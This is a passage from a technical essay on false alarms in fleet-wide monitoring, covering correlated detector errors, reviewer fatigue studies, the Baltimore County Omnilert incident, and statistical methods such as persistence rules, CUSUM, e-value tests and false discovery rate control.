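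Better models may also be less independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for which company made each model. But these figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they can't be used to estimate β for detectors that only flag or stay silent.

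Even very different models can't correct bad data that they all receive. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that vote on shared evidence, and the same is true of two detectors connected to one faulty sensor.

### One shared model or separate ones?

The main argument for a shared model is that it has more real events to learn from. A site with one event every 50 years has too few to train its own detector, while ten years of records from the whole fleet contain about 60. Engineers also have only one model to test, and a single update can fix a blind spot at every site.

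A fleet also allows comparisons between sites. Hendrickx, Meert and colleagues (2019), in *A general anomaly detection framework for fleet-based condition monitoring of machines*, look for machines that behave differently from the rest of their fleet, an approach that requires no historical data. They assume that most machines are healthy and that all run under similar conditions. A fault that affects most of the fleet at once would therefore be hard to detect with their method.

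Epic's sepsis software seems to support local models, but its improvement can't be credited to local tuning alone. The original version had static coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under its ROC curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests. Hospitals can tune the second version on their own patients. In the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues, it did better than the original at all four health systems, with areas of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But Epic had also switched to a more flexible type of model, and the study didn't include a test of the new version without tuning.

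A shared model with a separate threshold for each site is probably a better starting point than 300 separate models. Setting a threshold for α requires only quiet data, and one site's 105,120 decisions a year are just enough to set α at 10⁻⁵ with the ranking method described earlier. In the example with ten bad sites, lowering α to 10⁻⁵ at those sites would cut the fleet's false alarms from about 10,800 a year to 315. It would also lower d there, but if events are spread evenly, the ten sites together have only 0.2 events a year, so this could add at most 0.2 misses a year.

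Local thresholds don't remove a blind spot that sites share, because the model gives the same kinds of events low scores at every site. The thresholds also need resetting as conditions change. With α at 10⁻⁵, a site has about one false alarm a year, so engineers would need many years of alarm counts from that site to tell that α had doubled. They would have to monitor the distribution of scores instead, using drift detectors, which Singh found can raise false alarms of their own.

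Installing each update at ten sites first would limit the damage from a bad one but would delay good updates at the other 290. If a faulty update sets off a false alarm at every site that receives it, staff would get ten alarms instead of 300. But if it makes the detector miss real events, the first ten sites would probably show nothing unusual, since together they have a real event only once every five years. Engineers would need to stage events at those sites before updating the rest.

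## How do people respond when most alarms are false?

In the running example, checking false alarms takes about 14 hours a day, or 5,256 hours a year. That is roughly three full-time jobs, but covering the desk day and night takes about five people. Each of them would see about 6,300 false alarms and one real alarm a year.

One person on duty can keep up on average, because a false alarm arrives about every 17 minutes. But alarms don't arrive evenly, so some have to wait while the reviewer deals with earlier ones. If alarms are independent, with an average gap of g minutes between them, and each takes s minutes to check, then

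$$\text{average wait} = \frac{s^2}{2(g-s)}$$

If each check takes ten minutes, an alarm waits 7.5 minutes on average before anyone looks at it. If each check takes 15 minutes, the average wait is more than an hour, and above about 17 minutes the backlog never clears. Real alarms wait in the same queue, so reviewers have a strong incentive to check quickly.

### The reviewer as a second detector

A reviewer who dismisses a real alarm has the same effect as a detector that never raised it. If h is the share of real alarms that the reviewer recognises, the whole system's detection rate is d × h. With d at 95% and six events a year, the fleet misses:

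| Real alarms recognised (h) | System's detection rate | Misses per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0.30 |
| 93% | 88% | 0.70 |
| 70% | 67% | 2.01 |
| 50% | 48% | 3.15 |

In return, the reviewer spares responders most of the false alarms. A reviewer who dismisses 99% of these would leave 315 false callouts a year, the same as a detector with an α of 10⁻⁵. But if the reviewer also dismisses 30% of real alarms, the system catches 67% of events. In the simple model used earlier, raising the detector's threshold to reach an α of 10⁻⁵ gave a detection rate of 68%. This reviewer would therefore add 5,256 hours of work a year without improving on a stricter threshold.

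### Crying wolf

Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of participants responded at roughly the rate at which they expected alarms to be true. The rest answered nearly all alarms or nearly none.

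Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms look alike. If one alarm is worth answering, so are the others, and someone who answers a random quarter of them will catch only a quarter of the real events. At the costs assumed earlier, an alarm with a 2% chance of being real was well worth answering, but someone who matched that probability by answering only 2% of such alarms would miss 98% of the real events.

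People do much better if they can check an alarm before responding. *Decision-Making and Response Strategies in Interaction with Alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants. When participants had no way to check and at least half of the alarms were false, most of them left a significant number unanswered. This happened dramatically less when they had data that could confirm or refute an alarm, even when checking took more effort. The benefit depended on participants' workload, which is a concern for a monitoring desk with a queue of alarms.

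False alarms and misses damage trust in different ways. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming that all is well when it is silent). Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested this distinction in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. Their participants flew simulated drones, searched for targets on the ground and monitored the aircraft's gauges with an automatic alert. False alarms mainly made people less ready to act on the alert. Misses made them watch the gauges more closely, which left less attention for the search.

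The two kinds of trust aren't fully separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley described a later experiment, in which they found that an alert prone to misses reduced only reliance, while one prone to false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. Lower reliance could be useful, since people who distrust silence may check the sites themselves. But nobody can watch 300 sites unaided, and the fleet's staff would hardly ever learn of a miss. They would probably stop believing the alarms long before they had reason to doubt the silence.

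The cry-wolf effect doesn't always appear outside the laboratory. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths. Of these, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts or that responses were slower. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

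Controllers watch the same traffic as the alerting system, so they can judge an alert almost at once. Someone who gets an alarm from one of 300 distant sites can't see what is happening there. The false-alert rates in this study and the laboratory experiments were also well below that of the running example, where more than 99.9% of alarms are false, so their results can't be extended to it with much confidence.

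### Why reviewers miss rare targets

Even reviewers who open every alarm may fail to recognise the real ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched simulated baggage X-rays for targets. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. This is probably because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner.

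In the running example, only 0.018% of the alarms a person reviews contain a target, a share equal to the detector's precision. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied targets nearly that rare in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport screening. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. However, the players had nothing at stake, and only particular items were that rare in the game, whereas an alarm reviewer rarely sees a real event of any kind.

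Some of the effect in laboratory studies comes from careless key presses. People who have pressed "no" many times in a row can press it again before they register what they have seen. In *Rare Targets Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their last answer, and the extra misses disappeared. But Wolfe and colleagues (2007) used harder, more realistic baggage images in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, and letting people correct their answers did not eliminate the extra misses.

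Experts working with real patients show the effect too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so half the cases they saw had cancer, they missed 12%. They knew the session was a test, which may explain part of the improvement.

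An earlier radiology experiment, *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Rockette and colleagues, 2003), found no such effect. Its 14 observers read chest images in which the share with a given abnormality ranged from 2% to 28%, and this share made no significant difference to their accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve. The two results may be compatible, because low prevalence seems mainly to make people demand stronger evidence before they say yes. Like a stricter threshold, this leads to more misses but leaves the area under the curve unchanged.

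Airport security managers counter this by inserting fictional threats into the images that screeners see. Staged alarms could work the same way, and would also serve as positive controls for the reviewer. But to make 1% of alarms look real, the fleet's operator would have to add about 310 staged alarms a year, and Wolfe's volunteers still missed 30% of targets at that rate. Reaching 10% would take about 3,500 a year, or nearly ten a day, and add 580 hours of checking. Reviewers would also have to treat every staged alarm as possibly real, and the operator would need a reliable way to cancel it before anyone called the police.

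### Alarms in intensive care

Hospital staff use the term "alarm fatigue" for the slower, less reliable responses caused by too many alarms. The best-known count comes from *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, for which Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from bedside monitors in five intensive-care units in San Francisco. In 31 days, the monitors of 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, more than twice as many as the entire fleet in the running example.

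The team checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. That leaves about 11% real, a precision roughly 600 times that of the running example. Unlike the fleet's reviewers, a nurse in such a unit sees real emergencies often enough to remember what they look like.

Higher percentages usually include alarms that were correct but needed no action. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) cites studies in which 74% to 99% of hospital monitor alarms needed no action. Its abstract gives the same range as the false-positive rate of home monitoring in Britain's National Health Service, but the cited studies don't support that claim. The only figure it cites for home monitoring is 59.7%, from patients with implanted heart devices.

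In *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), Bonafide, Localio and colleagues used cameras in the rooms of 100 children to measure how quickly nurses responded to alarms. About 0.5% of the 11,745 alarms needed action. Nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond, but 1.2 minutes when the monitor signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm. They also responded about twice as fast to patients whose earlier alarms had needed intervention.

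So the nurses used the type of alarm and the patient's history to decide which alarms could wait. This is much better than ignoring alarms at random, but it fails when an emergency begins with a routine-looking alarm in a patient who has been stable. The study was observational, so it can't show how much faster nurses would have been with fewer false alarms.

### Do security analysts mind false positives?

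The evidence from security operations centres comes more from analysts' opinions than from measurements. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detectors produce an overwhelming number of alerts. Only five agreed that their tools frequently miss events, perhaps because analysts rarely find out about misses.

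The "99%" in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate for one centre. Survey respondents gave very different numbers. One said 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200 were.

Kokulu and colleagues had reached an apparently opposite conclusion from earlier interviews. They found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem, according to Alahmadi and colleagues. Nuisance alarms may explain much of the disagreement. One interviewee described a customer that sells a fold-down table called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because a real attack would look much the same. Another common source of nuisance alarms was a rule that correctly reported outdated versions of Java, which many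 companies knowingly keep.

An analyst who regards such alarms as the tool working correctly may say that false positives are rare, while another with the same workload who counts every wasted check may say 99%. But the two studies interviewed different people, and Alahmadi and colleagues found theirs through contacts with senior managers, so real differences between centres could also explain part of the gap.

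Some analysts who worked for outside customers said that even when they had too many alarms, they passed on almost anything suspicious because they feared fines or looking incompetent. This protects the analyst but moves the false alarms to the customer, who usually knows less about them. Ndichu and colleagues write that other analysts suppress whole categories of alert or read only those that the tool rates as severe. An attacker who knows these habits can try to stay within the categories that nobody reads.

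The 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target is a well-known case of an ignored alarm. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a newly installed tool detected the attackers' malicious software, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Security staff had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of such software. Earlier false alarms may have made the staff sceptical, but that is a guess. Ndichu and colleagues found few field studies of any remedy for alert fatigue. They cite evidence that analysts make worse decisions when they face many false alarms, but it comes from analysts' own impressions.

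### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

False alarms can also cause harm when people believe them. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting with friends for a ride home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, an AI system that searches school camera footage for guns, flagged him as possibly holding one.

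According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled it. But at 7:17 the principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. In an interview quoted in the BBC's *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*, Allen described "like eight cop cars" and officers with guns drawn. The officers handcuffed and searched him, and found no gun.

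Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Banner, a local news outlet. The principal opened a link in a text message, then paused the video to enlarge the image. Investigators noted that a user who zooms in on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after police had cleared the school grounds.

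Most people who received the alert had no part in reviewing it. The district notifies principals and other staff "for awareness purposes", while its safety department decides whether to call the police. But anyone who sees an alarm can act on it, so every extra recipient adds another chance of a mistaken response. Suppose the running example's fleet sends each of its 31,536 false alarms a year to 15 people, and each person has a one in 10,000 chance per alarm of overlooking the cancellation and calling the police. That would cause about 47 unnecessary police responses a year.

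The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and hold training twice a year. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the office also found the district loses control over an alert once police are involved. A cancellation therefore has to reach the police as reliably as the alarm did.

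Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. They want a court to bar the district from using systems like Omnilert's until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*.

The lawsuit alleges that over 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. According to the inspector general's figures, as reported by Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. This implies that fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's flags required a police call. But some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so they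 weren't all errors. In 2024 the superintendent offered to share a report of false alarms from things like water guns, according to WYPR (2024), a local radio station.

The students also allege that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If such scores were accurate, nine in ten alerts with that score would involve a gun. That seems unlikely when fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts needed the police, unless nearly all the others had much lower scores. An official who sees "90%" beside a picture may reasonably take the alert more seriously than the system's record justifies.

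These numbers don't measure how many guns the system catches. When a board member asked in 2024 what the cameras had found, the superintendent called the system mainly a deterrent. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that an AI detector in another district identified six real firearms. A student injured in a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to identify the gunman's pistol before the shooting began. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations in either lawsuit.

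### From 700 events to 11

Nuclear inspectors also have a lot to review, but they have more time to do it. The International Atomic Energy Agency maintained over 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021, according to *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* by Wagman and Nicula-Golovei. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, also review footage recorded between their visits, to confirm that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use.

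The European Commission's research service has built an AI tool for nuclear safeguards that picks out periods when something relevant may have happened. In an example from the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool reduced the number of events for close review in a six-month period from 700 to 11. At ten minutes per event, review time would fall from 117 hours to less than two.

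A filter like this may also help inspectors miss fewer of the events that matter. Suppose that five of the 700 events matter and the tool keeps all five. The share of reviewed events that matter would then rise from 0.7% to 45%. Over a similar range, the miss rate of Wolfe's volunteers fell from 30% to 7%. If inspectors' miss rate fell in the same way, the tool could wrongly discard up to a quarter of the relevant events and inspectors would still find as many as they would without it. Trained inspectors may miss far fewer events than volunteers do, and the tool could then discard only a much smaller share before inspectors found fewer than they would without it.

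The Joint Research Centre says that the tool still spots "everything that matters", but it gives no miss rate. It describes lengthy testing with the inspectors before the rollout, and such testing could measure the miss rate if inspectors also reviewed the events that the tool discarded. Testing a filter only on events it should remove can't measure how many real events it misses. Misro and colleagues, for example, report that their filter for patient alarms suppressed 82 of 98 simulated false alarms, but a filter that suppressed every alarm, including the real ones, would have suppressed all 98.

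Relevant activity at a nuclear site is presumably mostly routine and declared, so inspectors should have plenty of examples to test the tool on. Diversion is harder to test because there may be no recorded examples, and anyone attempting it would try to make the footage look uneventful. If the tool discards that footage, no inspector will look at it closely, even if reviewing 11 events instead of 700 keeps them alert. Estimating that risk would require staged diversions in which people try to get past the tool.

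## Which ways of combining evidence cut false alarms, and what do they cost?

Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but causes many more misses. In the simple model used earlier, lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ removed 99% of false alarms but also reduced the detection rate from 95% to 68%. That detector makes each decision without using the others. Combining several decisions, or several detectors, can often achieve the same reduction in false alarms with fewer misses, as long as the errors don't all happen together.

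### Persistence rules

A persistence rule sounds an alarm only after several flags close together. Suppose engineers loosen the threshold until α is 1%, then require three flags in any five consecutive decisions. If wrong flags are independent, the chance that a given set of five contains at least three is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.01^k\,0.99^{5-k}\approx 10^{-5}$$

At an α of 1%, the rule cuts false alarms across the fleet from 315,360 a year to about 180. About 310 sets of five qualify each year, but many overlap, so they produce fewer separate alarms.

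The share of events the rule detects depends on how long they last. At an α of 1%, the model's detection rate per decision is 99.2%. If scores during an event are independent too, the rule catches 97.6% of events that span three decisions and over 99.9% of those that span four. But each event in the running example has so far fallen within a single decision, and the rule would miss practically all of those. Even for long events, the alarm comes at least ten minutes after the first flag. *Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026), a paper on wireless sensing, accounts for this kind of delay by counting an event as missed if the first alarm comes after a deadline or after the event has ended.

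The three-in-five rule helps most with weak events that last. Suppose events raise the score by 2.5 standard deviations instead of 4.74 and span five decisions. A single-decision threshold with α at 10⁻⁵ would catch 18% of them over the five decisions, while the three-in-five rule would catch 63%.

All of this assumes independent errors. The table shows what happens when wrong flags tend to follow one another, with α still at 1%:

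| Chance that a wrong flag is followed by another | False alarms per year, one per run of flags | False alarms per year, three-in-five rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 312,000 | 180 |
| 10% | 284,000 | 3,800 |
| 50% | 158,000 | 40,000 |
| 90% | 32,000 | 26,000 |

In the last row, most runs of wrong flags are long enough to satisfy the rule, so the rule removes only about a fifth of the alarms that simple merging would leave. An engineer who multiplied probabilities would have predicted 180 false alarms a year but got 26,000. The only safe way to set such a rule is to run it on recorded quiet data from the sites and count the alarms.

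Factories have used persistence rules for decades. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, describes tests that the Western Electric Company proposed in 1956. One raises an alarm when two of three successive readings are more than two standard deviations from the mean on the same side. Another raises an alarm when four of five successive readings are more than one standard deviation from the mean on the same side. With independent, normally distributed readings, either test would still give a fleet of 300 sites tens of thousands of false alarms a year.

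Averaging readings has a similar effect, and Adnan also calculates the delay it causes. In an example with one reading a second, averaging the latest two gave false-alarm and missed-alarm rates of 7.9% each and an average delay of 1.33 seconds. Averaging the latest eight cut both rates to 0.3% but raised the delay to 3.1 seconds. If the plant can tolerate a delay of only two seconds, the best choice is to average four, with error rates of 2.3%. These calculations also assume independent readings.

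Implanted defibrillators shock the heart out of dangerous rhythms. *State of the art of ICD programming* describes devices that act only when 12 of 16, 18 of 24 or 30 of 40 heartbeats are too fast. Doctors had worried that waiting longer would make more patients faint. In the PREPARE trial, which used the 30-of-40 rule, 9% of patients received shocks in the first year, compared with 17% of a control group. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* reports that fainting caused by abnormal rhythms did not increase.

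PREPARE was not randomised and changed several settings at once, so the longer wait may account for only part of the improvement. In a later trial, MADIT-RIT, delaying treatment also reduced inappropriate therapy. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that the probability of an inappropriate shock in that trial was 5%, compared with 13% to 17% in early trials.

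Waiting works well here partly because many fast rhythms stop without help. In an earlier trial, 34% of one type of episode ended during the few seconds that the device took to charge. Ignoring short events is then an advantage, but it would be a serious flaw in a break-in detector, because a break-in can do all its damage within ten minutes. For the orbital data centre discussed earlier, Turyshev therefore keeps simple hard limits for immediate hazards and uses persistence rules to protect components.

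### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

A persistence rule treats a score just above the threshold the same as one far above it, and ignores anything just below. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, uses the whole score. It keeps a running total W of the evidence that something has changed:

$$W_{\text{new}}=\max(W_{\text{old}}+s,\;0),\qquad s=\log f_1(x)-\log f_0(x)$$

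Here x is the latest score, f₀ is its probability density on quiet data and f₁ is its density during an event. The new evidence s, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀, is positive when the score fits an event better and negative when it fits quiet data better. The total W can't go below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up negative evidence that a later event would have to offset. CUSUM sounds an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b.

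Engineers describe the false alarms of such a procedure by its average run length, the average number of decisions before a false alarm if no event ever happens. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review the main results. The average run length of CUSUM is at least eᵇ, and when it is long, the average detection delay is roughly

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\log(\text{average run length})}{I}$$

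where I, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one decision provides during an event. In the normal model, I = D²/2, where D is again the number of standard deviations by which an event raises the score.

Suppose each of the 300 sites has a false alarm once a century on average. That sounds extremely rare, but the fleet then has three a year, or one every four months. A century is about 10.5 million decisions, so b has to be 16.2. The table compares CUSUM with a threshold on single decisions that has the same average run length, for events that last until someone notices them:

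| Rise in score (D) | Average delay, CUSUM | Average delay, single-decision threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 minutes | 6 hours |
| 2 | 40 minutes | 5 days |
| 1 | 2.7 hours | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 11 hours | 7.6 years |

CUSUM's detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length between false alarms, so making false alarms rarer adds relatively little delay. Reducing them from one per site-year to one per site-century cuts the fleet's total from 300 a year to three and makes detection about 40% slower. At that lower rate, if CUSUM caught all six events a year, about two-thirds of alarms would be real. For a given average run length, no other procedure has a shorter worst-case average delay, as long as scores are independent and engineers know both f₀ and f₁.

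In practice they rarely know f₁, because they have seen few events, and bursts can make the calculation for f₀ wrong. Suppose a site's score changes only once every ten decisions, perhaps because its sensor updates slowly, and CUSUM is set for D = 1. CUSUM then counts each piece of evidence ten times. By a standard approximation, each site would have about one false alarm a day instead of one a century.

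Setting the threshold on real quiet data avoids this but can make the detector nearly useless. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to tune several common drift detectors to raise no false alarms on quiet data. Two of them still raised false alarms at every setting tried. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, raised none only at a threshold where it missed every change in one benchmark.

An average run length also doesn't determine when false alarms occur. In an extreme case, a detector could have a 50% chance of a false alarm at its first decision and otherwise stay silent for 200 years. Its average run length would be a century, yet about 150 of the 300 sites would sound an alarm within five minutes of installation. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that CUSUM belongs to a class of procedures that can't concentrate false alarms this early. If their threshold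 guarantees an average run length of a century, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is at most 1%.

### Tests that stay valid however long they run

Some operators may want a stronger guarantee than a long average time between false alarms. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists two common ones, a limit on the chance of any false alarm by a set date and a limit on the chance of one ever occurring. The second requires an anytime-valid test, because it must hold however long monitoring continues and whenever someone decides to stop.

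Such tests use e-values. An e-value is a number, never negative, whose average is at most 1 when nothing is happening. One can think of it as the payout on a $1 bet that the site is not quiet. If the site is quiet, the bet makes no profit on average. The test starts with $1 and stakes all its money on every decision, so its wealth is the product of the e-values so far. Ville's inequality limits how lucky it can get:

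$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches }1/\alpha)\le\alpha$$

*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses this result to monitor deployed machine-learning models, raising an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. Here α is the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test, no longer the rate per decision.

One simple e-value starts from a decision's p-value, the chance that quiet data would produce a score at least as high:

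$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

If p is uniform between 0 and 1 on quiet data, as it should be, the average of e is exactly 1. A p of 0.001 multiplies the wealth by about 16, a p of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p near 1 halves it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) applies this rule to day-long runs of simulated power readings.

Suppose each site in the fleet sounds an alarm when its wealth reaches 1,000. The chance that a site ever has a false alarm is then at most 0.1%, so the whole fleet should expect at most 0.3 false alarms over its entire lifetime. The drawback is that the wealth shrinks during quiet periods. Although e averages 1, its logarithm averages

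$$-\log 2+\tfrac12\approx-0.19$$

A few large wins keep the average of e at 1, but on a typical quiet decision the test loses money. After one quiet day of 288 decisions, the logarithm has fallen by about 56, and the $1 has become roughly 10⁻²⁴ dollars. Gains during a new event have to make up that loss before they can count towards the alarm. If every decision during the event has a p of 0.001, each adds 2.76 to the logarithm. An event at the start would set off the alarm in three decisions, or 15 minutes. After one quiet day it takes 23 decisions, almost two hours, and after a quiet year it takes more than 25 days.

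Restarting the test every morning would remove the old losses, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If the threshold stays at 1,000, daily restarts at 300 sites could produce up to 110 false alarms a year.

An e-detector does something similar continuously. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, describe one version, which is CUSUM with e-values in place of likelihood ratios:

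$$M_t=\max\{M_{t-1},\,1\}\times e_t$$

Topping the wealth up to $1 before the next bet whenever it has fallen below that means winnings during an event never have to make up for earlier losses. But after t decisions the test may have received up to t dollars, so its average wealth can be as high as t instead of 1. The chance of a false alarm by decision t can therefore be as high as t/b, where b is the alarm threshold, and a false alarm may become certain if monitoring goes on long enough. With b set for a run length of a century, detecting the same event takes six decisions, or 30 minutes, however long the site has been quiet. The drawback is that the fleet could have about three false alarms a year instead of 0.3 in its lifetime.

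There is also a way to keep the lifetime guarantee at a much lower cost than the plain product. The test can divide its initial $1 among all possible starting times and leave each share unbet until its time comes. Dandapanthula and Ramdas suggest giving the jth decision a share of 1/(j(j+1)), since these shares add up to 1. An event that starts at decision ν then needs at most log(ν(ν+1)) of extra evidence. For the same event as before:

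| Quiet time before the event | Plain product | Divided stake | e-detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 1.9 hours | 35 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 30 days | 2.1 days | 50 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 year | 25 days | 55 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Limit on the fleet's expected false alarms | 0.3 ever | 0.3 ever | About 3 a year |

So the plain product is slow mostly because it bets everything from the first day, and only slightly because of the lifetime guarantee. The difference is larger for weaker events, since each decision then recovers less. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) takes a middle course by limiting the chance of any false alarm within a moving time window.

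A guarantee "for ever" still depends on correct p-values. If a faulty sensor keeps repeating a reading with a p-value of 1%, each repeat multiplies the wealth by five, so the wealth grows 3,125-fold in 25 minutes. One mildly unusual reading, repeated this way, would be enough to set off an alarm at a threshold of 1,000.

### Confirmation by a second detector

Another approach is to sound an alarm only when two detectors agree. If their errors are independent, their false-positive rates multiply, so an α of 10⁻³ for each becomes 10⁻⁶ for the pair, and the fleet's false alarms fall from 31,536 a year to 32. The detection rates also multiply, so two rates of 95% give 90%, which raises the expected misses from 0.3 a year to about 0.6. This is still much better than using a stricter threshold, because in the simple model a single detector with α at 10⁻⁶ would catch only 49% of events.

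Engineers can avoid lowering the pair's detection rate by loosening both thresholds. With α at 0.32% for each detector, the pair has a combined α of 10⁻⁵ and, in the same model, a detection rate of 95.5%. It would raise 315 false alarms a year, compared with 31,536 for the original detector, and miss slightly fewer events.

The second check only has to run when the first detector flags something. In the running example, that happens for about 86 of the 86,400 decisions made each day, so the second check can be slow or expensive. It could be a larger model or a drone sent to look at the site. The time it takes adds to the delay, and an event that ends before the check begins may leave nothing to confirm.

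Requiring two detectors to agree prevents fewer false alarms when their errors are not independent. In the beta-factor calculation, the pair raises 346 false alarms a year instead of 32 if just 1% of each detector's false positives have a cause that also triggers the other. A second detector that checks the first one's alarms also gets unusually difficult cases, because each is either a real event or something harmless that has already triggered the first. For example, the detector of hijacked AI agents that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an α more than three times higher on harmless sessions that resembled attacks than on ordinary ones.

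The best second detector therefore measures something different from the first. Turyshev recommends at least two physically different measurements for critical functions such as coolant flow, because a sensor's failure can look exactly like the fault it is meant to detect. When a rabbit sets off a microwave sensor at a fence, a second microwave sensor would detect it too, but a camera may show that the alarm is false.

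### False discovery rate across sites

The methods so far examine each site separately. When many sites report at once, operators may care less about the number of false alarms than about the share of alarms that are false. Statisticians call the expected value of that share the false discovery rate (FDR), counting the share as zero when there are no alarms.

The standard way to control it is a procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. It takes one p-value from each of K sites, ranks them from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank r at which

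$$p_{(r)}\le\frac{r\,q}{K}$$

It then flags the r sites with the smallest p-values. If the p-values are independent, the FDR is at most q. With 300 sites and q at 10%, a site flagged alone needs a p-value of 0.033% or less. If 30 sites are flagged together, each needs a p-value of only 1% or less, because a few false alarms among 30 are a small share.

That relief depends on many sites having events at the same time. With six unrelated events a year, two would fall within the same five minutes about once every 5,800 years, so in practice r is almost always 0 or 1. At r = 1 the limit is q/K, the same as the Bonferroni correction.

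A low FDR can also be badly misleading when events are rare. Suppose the fleet applies the procedure every five minutes with q at 10%. In a round with no events, any alarm is false, so the FDR equals the chance of an alarm, which is 10%. Over a year, about 10,500 of the 105,120 rounds would produce a false alarm, and at most six would produce a real one. More than 99.9% of the rounds with an alarm would therefore be false alarms. The FDR would still be at most 10% in every round, because it is an average that counts the nine in ten rounds without an alarm as zero.

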